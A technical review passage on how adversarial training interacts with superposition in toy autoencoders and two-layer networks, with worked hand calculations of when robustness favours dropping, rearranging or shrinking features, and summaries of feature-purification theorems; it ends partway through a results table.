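# Adversarial training and superposition in toy models: how robustness trades against the number of features represented

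## Superposition, adversarial training and the question that joins them

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input ("contains a dog's ear", "is written in French") that the network represents, usually as a direction in the layer's activation space. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Activity in one feature then shows up faintly in the readings of others. Researchers call this effect interference.

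Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on photographs altered by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training, the most common remedy, uses such altered images as training data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that interference makes networks vulnerable to these alterations, because many tiny changes to unrelated features can add up to a large false reading in one feature. If that is right, a network can become robust only by reducing superposition, and so representing fewer features. The researchers were unsure how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains, and noted that there are good explanations that don't involve superposition.

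### The toy autoencoder

In a real language or image network nobody has the full list of features, so nobody can say exactly how many a layer holds. Elhage and colleagues avoided the difficulty by making up the data. Their input is a vector x of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. Every feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. The network squeezes x into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x:

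h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is an m × n matrix whose column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The second line multiplies by the transpose of W, adds a bias bᵢ to each output and applies the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and summed over features and inputs. Many later experiments set every importance to 1.

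Putting the two lines together gives the output for a single feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and Wᵢ. Without the ReLU, overlap never lowers the loss, and with independent features the network does best by keeping the m most important ones and dropping the rest.

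The smallest example of what the ReLU changes has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the two features point in opposite directions along the same line, an arrangement known as an antipodal pair, and the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the first output is 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so both are exactly right. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active at once. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0.

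How often that happens decides whether sharing is worthwhile. The pair's expected squared error, summed over both features, is p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always outputting the average value of the other has an error of p/3 − p²/4. With dense features (p = 1), the pair's error is four times larger, 1/3 against 1/12. At p = 0.1 it is about nine times smaller, 0.003 against 0.031, and the two errors are equal at p = 4/7. The pair's advantage with sparse features depends on the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that for two features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of the variance as the features become sparser, while a purely linear decoder can never recover more than half. They therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can still recover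 the features to within a stated tolerance.

Negative interference adds no loss as long as only one feature is active at a time. Positive interference is harder to remove, and the bias helps remove it. Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. On dense data, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

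In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours 72 degrees away and two more directions 144 degrees away. With columns of length 1, a feature at full strength adds +0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the far ones. The ReLU removes only the negative interference. A bias of −0.31 would silence the neighbours but would also cut the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate with longer columns. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength is reconstructed as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature at half strength is reconstructed as 0.28. Trained networks end up in between, with a slight negative bias and columns a little longer than 1. This works because the interference is small or rare on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose other inputs.

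### Counting features and measuring their share of a dimension

Since a well-represented feature has a column of length near 1 and a feature that the network ignores has a column of length near 0, the sum of the squared column lengths roughly counts the features. That sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, and dividing by the width gives the usual measure of superposition:

features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m

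The pentagon with unit columns scores 5/2 = 2.5. Antipodal pairs score 2, and a network that stores its features at right angles scores at most about 1.

The second measure applies to one feature at a time. Its feature dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ over j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator how many features crowd into the same direction. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. Five times 2/5 is 2, the number of dimensions available, and Elhage and colleagues found that the dimensionalities add up to m in this way whenever the packing is efficient.

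Features per dimension is a convenient measure, but it does not distinguish between losing features and shrinking them. Suppose 40 features with unit columns share 20 dimensions, which gives a score of 2. The score falls to 1 if the network drops 20 features, or if it keeps all 40 and shortens every column to 0.71. A separate count of dropped features, those with a column length near zero, distinguishes the two cases.

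The measure also assumes that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on data about which words occur together in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, and the interference between them helps to reconstruct both. When the correlations are strong enough, a network can reconstruct all n features with a squared norm of only m, so the usual measure equals 1 however many features the layer represents. Most toy experiments on robustness draw their features independently, which keeps the measure meaningful but leaves out this helpful interference.

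### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. The attack budget, ε, limits the size of the change. In the toy autoencoders, this limit usually applies to the L2 norm of the change δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the attacker can concentrate the change on one feature or spread it over many. Image researchers often limit the change to each pixel instead, which is called an L∞ budget.

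The attacker looks for the input change that most increases the autoencoder's reconstruction error, since there is no class label to get wrong. The error is measured against the original x, so a network that copies its input perfectly is penalized for copying the perturbation too. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, set ε at 10% of the average input length. With their 100 features and p = 0.1, the typical input has length about 1.8, so the attacker can raise a single feature by 0.18 or all hundred by 0.018 each.

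The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct answer and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so an algorithm approximates it, either with one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest or with many smaller steps, returning to the edge of the budget whenever it oversteps. Mądry and colleagues found the multi-step version reliable enough to train image classifiers that withstood a wide range of attacks, and that these classifiers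 need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

Gradient attacks are weak in sparse toy models because most of the ReLUs are off on any given input, and the gradient through a ReLU that is off is zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore derived their attacks analytically. Gorton and Lewis mainly added a little noise to the input before taking one gradient step.

Much of the toy work minimises a softer objective than the nested one, a weighted mixture of clean and attacked loss:

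L_mix = α L(x) + (1 − α) L(x_adv)

The mixture of clean and adversarial loss goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which set α = 0.5 as a first guess and did not explore other values. Gorton and Lewis also used 0.5. The choice matters for any claim about what a network loses by becoming robust, because half of the loss still depends on how well it reconstructs clean inputs. A network trained only on adversarial inputs could represent fewer features, or different ones.

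### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and non-robust features

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. For autoencoders, the equivalents are clean and robust loss. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that it can also improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, but that on full datasets clean accuracy fell as the budget grew.

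The fall in clean accuracy is still large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture, depending on the dataset and the type of budget. About half of those comparisons used a related architecture, and the range for exact matches alone is 4.0 to 14.0 points. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy.

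One explanation for those lost points uses the idea of a non-robust feature, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines formally. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f be any function of the input, scaled to mean zero and variance one. The function is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps on clean data, but small perturbations can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

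Numbers help illustrate an example from Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average to the wrong side, so a classifier that relies on it is right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

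"Feature" has a different meaning here. Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function of the input, whether or not that function has its own direction in some layer, and their definition involves no limit on dimensions. A pattern can therefore be non-robust even in a network with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. A feature that is perfectly stable in the input can also become easy to attack because the network stores it in superposition with others. The features that are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense may in practice be the same ones that superposition makes easy to attack, but that needs evidence.

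### The question

Elhage and colleagues found that their autoencoders' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They predicted that robust models would perform worse because they would have to represent fewer features. They also briefly tried adversarial training and saw superposition fall. Gorton and Lewis developed the idea further in toy autoencoders and an image network, and argued that if robustness requires less superposition, a loss of capacity is unavoidable.

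Whether this is so depends on three separate questions. The first is whether adversarial training reduces superposition. This is not obvious even in small networks, since *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports cases in which adversarial training increased the number of features. The second is what the network gives up when superposition does fall. It might drop whole features, shrink them or merely rearrange them, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that it loses the non-robust features. The third is whether this loss explains the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Showing that superposition falls and that features are lost would not settle this, because in the example with 10,000 weak features accuracy falls without any shortage of dimensions.

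### Notation

The papers use conflicting symbols, so a careless reader can mistake a result for its opposite. From here on, n is the number of features, m the number of hidden dimensions, W the m-by-n weight matrix and p the probability that a feature is active, and figures from other papers are converted to match. Elhage and colleagues use the same n and m but usually give the sparsity S, or 1 − S. Gorton and Lewis also have n = 100 features and m = 20 dimensions, but their formula for features per dimension divides by n. It should divide by m, since dividing by 100 would give a score of about 1 at most. Elimadi swaps the letters, with n = 20 hidden dimensions and m = 100 features. Prieto and colleagues and Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses M for the number of features and N for the number of neurons.

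The letter p needs the most care because its meaning differs between papers. Tsipras and colleagues use it for the probability that the strong feature agrees with the label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the number of input components that carry evidence for each class. In that paper's classifiers, k is the number of classes and m is again the width.

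## Why attacks make packed features costly, worked by hand

When feature directions overlap, a small change to the input can move an output further than the change itself. A short calculation on the toy autoencoder shows how much further, and gives the attack budget above which a network does better to drop a feature than to keep it in superposition. The formulas and numbers below are new calculations unless they cite a source, and all of them can be checked by hand.

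### How far an attack can move one output

Write G = WᵀW. Its entry Gᵢⱼ = Wᵢ · Wⱼ is the overlap between features i and j. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the number that enters the ReLU for output i changes by Gᵢ · δ, where Gᵢ is row i of G. Among all changes of length ε, the one that points along the row has the largest effect (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

largest shift in output i = ε ‖Gᵢ‖, where ‖Gᵢ‖² = Σ over j of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Dᵢ

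When the columns have length 1, the squared shift is ε²/Dᵢ, by the definition of feature dimensionality. A feature with a dimension to itself moves by ε, one in an antipodal pair by 1.41ε, and one in the pentagon by 1.58ε.

For the pentagon and ε = 0.1, the best attack on one output raises that feature's input by 0.063, raises its two neighbours' inputs by 0.020 each and lowers the two far features' inputs by 0.051 each. The output rises by 0.158, although no input changes by more than 0.063. Elhage and colleagues computed the best attack on each output in this way and kept the most harmful one.

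If n unit columns spread evenly over m dimensions, every feature has D = m/n, and the squared shift is

ε² × n/m = ε² × features per dimension

Uneven arrangements are worse on average. For n unit columns, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps between different columns, with equality only when the columns spread evenly. Adding each column's squared overlap with itself, which is 1, and dividing by n gives an average ‖Gᵢ‖² of at least n/m. So as long as the columns have length 1, the number of features per dimension sets a floor on average vulnerability.

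A random change to the input typically moves an output much less than the best attack of the same length. Suppose 100 unit columns are spread evenly over 20 dimensions and the attack budget is 0.18, which is 10% of the typical input length at p = 0.1. The best attack moves an output by 0.18 × √5 = 0.40. A random change of length 0.18 typically moves it by 0.04, because in 100 dimensions a random direction has about a tenth of its length along any given row.

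Stevinson and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear classifiers. The most effective small change for turning class j into class k follows the difference between the two classes' readout directions, mapped back to the input, so it also changes inputs that belong to unrelated classes. The cosine similarity between this predicted change and attacks found by multi-step gradient search was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was zero.

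### What the ReLU changes

The formula describes the number that enters the ReLU. The output itself can move by less than this, never by more.

A negative bias protects outputs that are off. In the pentagon with squared column length 1.45 and bias −0.45, every reading starts at −0.45 on an empty input. The best attack shifts a reading by 1.45 × 1.58 = 2.29 times the budget ε, so nothing appears in the output until ε exceeds about 0.20. If a neighbouring feature is active at full strength, however, its interference has already raised the reading to almost exactly zero, and any further increase appears in full in the output. The longer columns also make features that are on more sensitive to attack, with outputs moving by 0.23 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.16 for unit columns.

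The ReLU also removes downward pushes on outputs that are already zero. In an antipodal pair, the attack that raises one output by 1.41ε lowers the other by the same amount. The total squared damage would be 4ε² in a linear network, but it is 2ε² with the ReLU when at most one feature is active. This may partly explain the dip in vulnerability that Gorton and Lewis found where networks store features as antipodal pairs. The formula alone does not predict this dip.

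They also point out that the best attack on a single output may be poor at raising the total squared error, which the loss measures. The next calculation therefore uses the attack that raises the total the most.

### Two features in one dimension

Two features again compete for one hidden dimension. If the network keeps only one, with W = [1, 0], its clean error is p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the dropped feature. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1], its clean error is p²/3. This error arises only when both features are active. In that case each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The two clean errors are equal at p = 4/7, or 1/p = 1.75.

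In their larger autoencoders, Gorton and Lewis put the onset of superposition at 1/p ≈ 1.7. That is good agreement for a model with two features, but the model's crossing point depends on how the features are distributed. If features are simply on or off, the errors are p(1 − p) for keeping one and 2p² for the pair, so the pair has the lower error only when p < 1/3, or 1/p > 3.

Comparing two candidate solutions could also miss a better third one. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that when features are dense and both matter, the best weights are close to 0.71 for both features, so each output is about (x₁ + x₂)/2. The expected squared error of this solution is p/3 − p²/4, the same as that of keeping one feature and outputting the mean of the other. An attack adds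 ε² to the error of both solutions, so the comparison with the pair is the same whichever one the network uses.

In the network that keeps one feature, an attack of length ε raises the kept output by ε, which adds ε² to the loss on every input. The dropped feature's output is constant, so the attacker can't change it.

In the antipodal pair, an attacker who raises one input by ε/√2 and lowers the other by the same amount moves the hidden value by √2 ε. If at most one feature is active, one output is then wrong by √2 ε and the loss rises by 2ε². If both are active, the output for the larger value is already too low by c, the smaller value, and the attacker lowers it by another √2 ε. This raises that output's squared error from c² to (c + √2 ε)², an increase of 2√2 cε + 2ε².

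For example, with x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first output falls from 0.30 to 0.16, and the total error rises from 0.50 to 0.66. Since c averages 1/3 and both features are active with probability p², the expected losses under attack are

one feature kept: p/3 − p²/4 + ε²

antipodal pair: p²/3 + 2ε² + 0.94 p²ε (approximately)

Dropping one feature of the pair gives a lower loss than keeping both when the attack terms, ε² + 0.94p²ε, exceed the pair's advantage on clean inputs, p/3 − 7p²/12. At p = 0.1 that advantage is 0.0275, so dropping a feature is better above ε ≈ 0.16. At p = 0.5 the advantage is 0.0208, and the threshold falls to ε ≈ 0.07. If half of the loss comes from clean inputs, as in most toy experiments, the attack terms count half as much, and the threshold at p = 0.1 rises to about 0.23.

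| p | Clean loss, one kept | Clean loss, pair | Budget above which dropping wins, attacked inputs only | The same, half-clean loss | 10% of mean input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.044 |

The approximation for the pair is a little too high when both features are active at nearly equal values, because the attacker can't push an output below zero. Integrating over those cases changes the thresholds by less than 0.01 at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.5 it raises them from 0.07 to 0.08 and from 0.12 to 0.14.

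If both features range from 0 to s instead of 0 to 1, every threshold is multiplied by s, so a fixed attack budget puts features with small values at risk first.

The usual attack budget, 10% of the mean input length, is about a sixteenth of what would make dropping a feature worthwhile at p = 0.1, and roughly 60% of it at p = 0.5. It is large enough only close to the onset of superposition, where the pair has almost no clean advantage. If the loss uses only attacked inputs, dropping a feature is better for p between about 0.53 and 0.57, which moves the onset from 1/p = 1.75 to about 1.9. With the half-clean loss, the onset moves to about 1.8.

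### One budget for many dimensions

Most toy autoencoders have more than one hidden dimension, and the attacker has a single budget for all of them. Suppose 20 orthogonal dimensions each hold an antipodal pair at p = 0.1. Ignoring inputs on which both members of a pair are active, the attack adds 2ε² to the loss, however the attacker divides the budget. Replacing one pair with a single feature doesn't reduce this added loss, because the attacker can use the whole budget on the other nineteen. The added loss falls by ε² only when every pair has been replaced, and by then the clean loss has risen by 20 × 0.0275 = 0.55.

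Dropping half of the represented features therefore helps only when the attack budget is above about 0.7. With 100 features in the input, that is 40% of the typical input length, or four times the usual budget of 10%. In their brief trial of adversarial training, Elhage and colleagues needed attacks of 80% of the input length to remove superposition completely. They attacked one randomly chosen feature at a time, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but both are far above the usual budget.

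Arrangements denser than pairs should be easier to disturb. Ordinary training adds features until one more would barely lower the clean loss, so a small extra loss from attacks can be enough to remove the last few. Pairs seem more stable. Elhage and colleagues found that networks stay at two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsities, which suggests that nearby alternatives have clearly higher loss in that range. A 10% attack budget should therefore thin out the densest packings and leave most pairs intact. Gorton and Lewis did measure a fall in features per dimension at that budget.

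### Dropping, rearranging and shrinking

The network can reduce the damage by dropping a feature, by keeping all its features but rearranging their directions, or by keeping the features and directions but shrinking the weights. These responses worsen performance on clean inputs by different amounts.

Dropping a feature adds its variance, which is roughly proportional to p, to the clean loss and removes the interference error the feature caused. In the two-feature example at p = 0.1, this makes the clean loss about nine times larger. Elimadi argues that adversarial training removes features because the target stays clean under attack, so every output the attacker disturbs adds to the loss, and dropping those features removes their contributions. He calls this argument conceptual, and it leaves out the variance that the dropped features add. The thresholds above count both effects and mark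 where they balance.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) works out which features an optimal network would drop in a related toy model with a quadratic activation and no attacks. Features compete for shares of dimensions, with the same threshold λ for all of them. A feature with importance v gets a full dimension if v > λ, is ignored if v < 2λ/(k − 1), and shares a dimension in between. Here k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variance comes from rare large values. If k is 3 or less, no feature shares a dimension. For the features used here at p = 0.1, k is about 16, so sharing is best for any importance between about 0.13λ and λ. If attacks made a feature less valuable to represent, then by the same logic the optimal network would first reduce its share of a dimension and then drop it.

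Rearranging adds much less clean loss when the features are sparse. Consider six features in four dimensions, which is 1.5 features per dimension in any arrangement. The network could use two antipodal pairs and give each of the other two features its own dimension, or it could use two triangles, each with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. In both arrangements, the network reconstructs a single active feature exactly. Ignoring inputs with three or more active features, the clean loss is 0.67p² for the pairs and 0.75p² for the triangles.

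With at most one feature active, the loss under attack is 2ε² for the pairs and 1.5ε² for the triangles. At p = 0.1, the triangles add less than 0.002 to the clean loss, while dropping a feature from a pair adds 0.0275. With unit columns, rearranging the features cannot bring the average of ‖Gᵢ‖² below the number of features per dimension, and the triangles already reach that minimum.

Shrinking the weights reduces the shifts that an attack causes, but it also shrinks the reconstruction of active features. Multiplying all of G by g scales the damage from an attack on an empty input by g², while a feature active at x is reconstructed as gx. With unshrunk weights and p = 0.1, dropping one feature of the antipodal pair began to give a lower loss at ε = 0.16. At that budget, setting g = 0.57 (columns of length 0.75) reduces the pair's loss under attack from 0.056 to about 0.043. A network that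 keeps one feature reaches only about 0.049 at its own best g. So when the weights can shrink, keeping both features remains better up to a larger budget.

The shrunken pair has a clean loss of 0.015, nearly five times that of the unshrunken pair and half that of the network that drops a feature. Features per dimension falls from 2 to 1.14, although the network still represents both features. In a wide network, shrinking has the same disadvantage as dropping because it weakens every active feature to protect against an attacker with only one budget.

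*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) proves that adversarial training of a linear regression can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, two standard methods that penalise large weights. The equivalence requires more data than parameters, a suitable attack radius and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero. Ridge shrinks all the weights, while the lasso also sets some to exactly zero, so even in a linear model adversarial training can shrink weights or remove them. The theorem does not apply directly to toy autoencoders, which have a ReLU and inputs that are never negative.

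### Average-case and worst-case interference

Gorton and Lewis explain the fall in superposition more generally. They suggest thinking of ordinary training as minimising the average interference over the training data, and of adversarial training as minimising the largest average interference over a set of datasets that differ from the training data:

ordinary training: minimise over θ the average of I(x, y; θ)

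adversarial training: minimise over θ the maximum, over out-of-distribution datasets, of that average

Here I stands for some measure of interference. Superposition works because interference is small or rare on typical inputs, so a network that must handle worst-case inputs should use less superposition. They present this as intuition, not as a formal derivation.

The argument's general approach is right, and the example with 100 features shows how large the gap between the worst case and the average can be (0.40 against 0.04). But it is missing several steps needed for a proof. Neither objective rewards the network for representing anything, so a network with W = 0, which has no interference, minimises both. The argument therefore doesn't show which objective leads to fewer features.

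A usable calculation must include both the benefit of representing features and the harm from interference. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of a simplified linear network as the sum of two terms of this kind. The two-feature calculation includes both, and dropping a feature lowers the worst-case loss only above a certain attack budget. Below that budget, the same pair is best for both clean and attacked inputs.

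The argument also does not determine the size of the worst case, because the set of out-of-distribution datasets has no stated connection to ε. An attacker with budget ε, by contrast, can shift an output by at most ε‖Gᵢ‖. Lower worst-case interference also does not require fewer features. The triangles lower it at the same number of features per dimension, and the shrunken pair lowers it while keeping both features.

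*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a related gap between average and worst cases. It studies the same network, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are either on or off, and examines when the network can tell exactly which features are on. With n features in m dimensions, well-spread directions allow this for up to about m/log n active features if those features are chosen at random. If it must work for every possible set of active features, the limit for the best-spread directions is about √m. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is roughly 700 active features against 100.

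Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds a similar contrast for networks that read features out linearly. With random feature directions, a width of about k log n is enough to read a given set of k active features reliably. Guaranteeing this for every set at once takes a width of about k² log n, which earlier work had shown cannot be improved by much.

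In both results, the worst case is an unlucky combination of features that are fully on, whereas an adversarial attack is a small change to an otherwise typical input. The theorems also concern fixed or randomly chosen weights and don't show which weights adversarial training would find.

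## Proofs about what adversarial training changes in two-layer networks

Several theorems describe the weights that training produces, mostly in two-layer classifiers, which add up the outputs of one layer of ReLU neurons. These theorems predate the superposition experiments or don't use them. They also assume enough neurons for every feature to have its own, which affects how much we can learn from them about superposition.

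### Small mixtures in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assume inputs of the form

x = Mz + ξ

Here z lists the values of n independent features, the columns of M are n orthogonal unit vectors, and ξ is noise. There are exactly as many features as input dimensions. About k features are active on each input, so p is roughly k/n, and k is smaller than √n. An active feature is positive or negative with equal probability and has a size between 1/√k and 1. A typical input has length about 1 before noise is added. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the features, with weights of similar size.

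Leaving out a small noise term, the network is

f(x) = Σ over neurons i of [ ReLU(wᵢ · x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ · x − b) ]

Each neuron does not respond to signals smaller than the threshold b, which ends up just under 1/√k. The network has n^(1+c) neurons for a small constant c, slightly more than the number of features.

The ideal network of this kind has "pure" neurons, each pointing along a single column of M. On any input, only the neurons for the k active features produce an output, so an attacker can change the label only through those neurons, which takes a perturbation of size about 1/√k. A linear classifier has no threshold, so the attacker can use all n features at once and needs a perturbation of only about 1/√n. With a million features and 150 active, these sizes are about 0.08 and 0.001 if every constant that the theorems leave open is set to 1.

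Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training does not find the pure network. A neuron that starts out slightly closer to one feature than to the others grows towards it, but it also picks up a little of everything else:

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/n) × Σ over j′ ≠ j of (± Mⱼ′)

They call the second part a dense mixture. It builds up because each gradient step moves the weights slightly in directions that correlate with the label, and one such direction is the sum of all the features, each with the sign it has in the label. Training on clean data doesn't remove the mixture, because it barely affects the network's output on sparse inputs. Even a network that starts with pure neurons would accumulate mixtures if ordinary training continued.

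In the example, each unwanted component is 0.00015, but a million of them together have length 0.15. A clean input changes a neuron's reading by about 0.00015 through the mixture. A perturbation of length ε along the mixture changes it by 0.15ε, a thousand times more per unit of length. All 150 active neurons shift in the same direction, so the output moves by 22.5ε. Since a typical output is about 1, a perturbation of length 0.044 can flip the predicted label. The pure network withstands perturbations about twice as long.

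Adversarial training then continues from these weights, with an L2 budget slightly below 1/√k. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the robust error against every attack within this budget tends to zero as n grows, even if training used only a one-step gradient attack. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. From this they conclude that adversarial training cleans a small part of each existing feature rather than learning new robust features or removing non-robust ones, a principle they call feature purification. In Elimadi's account, by contrast, whole features disappear.

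The proofs show an advantage for adversarial training only when k, the number of active features, is between about n^0.333 and n^0.4, which is 100 to 250 out of a million features. Within that range, adversarial training withstands a perturbation budget at most about n^0.1 times the budget that defeats ordinary training, or four times for a million features.

The proof also doesn't track the mixtures as they disappear. It bounds how far the weights are from their large components, and this bound has the same order of magnitude before and after adversarial training. The removal is inferred from the network's robustness, because a network that still responded to the mixtures would fail against a strong attack. Allen-Zhu and Li say they cannot tell exactly which features the network ends up with, because a network trained against a weak attack may remove only part of the mixture.

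Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, prove purification more directly for almost the same data. They study which networks come close to the lowest possible loss, without analyzing how training proceeds. On clean data, many networks with mixed neurons come close. Among networks close to the lowest adversarial loss, the share of neurons that represent more than one feature tends to zero. This happens because one active feature is enough to switch a neuron on, and the neuron then also passes on perturbations to its inactive features. If each neuron mixes ten features, the damage from an attack grows by a factor of about √10, or three. But the theorem holds fixed the total weight that the network gives to each feature, so the network cannot drop any features.

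Allen-Zhu and Li also tested their principle on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. In single layers, they compared each neuron's weights after ordinary training with its weights after further adversarial training, and found them similar for most neurons. They stopped adversarial training once accuracy recovered because neurons can drift much further in longer training, so some of the similarity comes from stopping early. Separately, they rebuilt 100 images from learned features and needed fewer features at once if the features came from a robust network.

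In the theory, the robust network is also an optimal solution on clean data, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. In the experiments, however, adversarial training that started from the ordinary weights, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, raised ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to 46.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.9% to 73.7%.

### Robust features in place of non-robust ones

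Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, use data in which some features are non-robust by construction. Each image consists of several patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. All these features are orthogonal, and a patch has far more dimensions than there are features. In each image, a few patches contain the class's robust feature at strength α, and many contain its non-robust feature at strength β, all with added noise. An attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, which lies between β and α. The attacker can therefore replace a non-robust feature with that of another class, but can only weaken a robust one.

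The network has a group of filters for each class, and each filter is applied to every patch. The activation is a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. Early in ordinary training, a filter's weight on a feature therefore grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch had the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen had the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Once that weight is large enough to classify the training data well, the gradient shrinks, and the weight on the robust feature stops growing while it is still small. Li and Li prove that the resulting network is almost always right on clean data and almost always wrong under an attack that swaps the non-robust features, even if the attacker doesn't know the network's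 weights.

Adversarial training starts in the same way. But as the weights on the non-robust feature grow, the attack on it becomes stronger, until it erases the feature and the growth stops. The attack can never erase the robust feature. In the simulation, where ε is 1.2, the attack removes at most 60% of the robust feature, which lowers that feature's growth rate from 8 to about 0.5 because the activation is cubic. The robust feature still grows slowly after the non-robust feature has stopped, so it eventually dominates. Li and Li prove that the network becomes almost always right, even under attack.

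The simulation had two classes, 16 patches of 100 dimensions and 100 filters per class. During adversarial training, the network first reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy and the weights on the robust feature began to rise at around epoch 150, while the weights on the non-robust feature levelled off.

In this theorem, the network relies mainly on one feature per class after either standard or adversarial training, so the number of features doesn't fall. Adversarial training changes which feature that is. It doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because either of the two features is enough to classify clean images.

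Li and Li also looked for this change in image networks. To isolate non-robust features, they constructed images whose internal representations in an ordinarily trained network matched those of real images. They isolated robust features the same way, using an adversarially trained network. They then measured how well newly trained networks classified these images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
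|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
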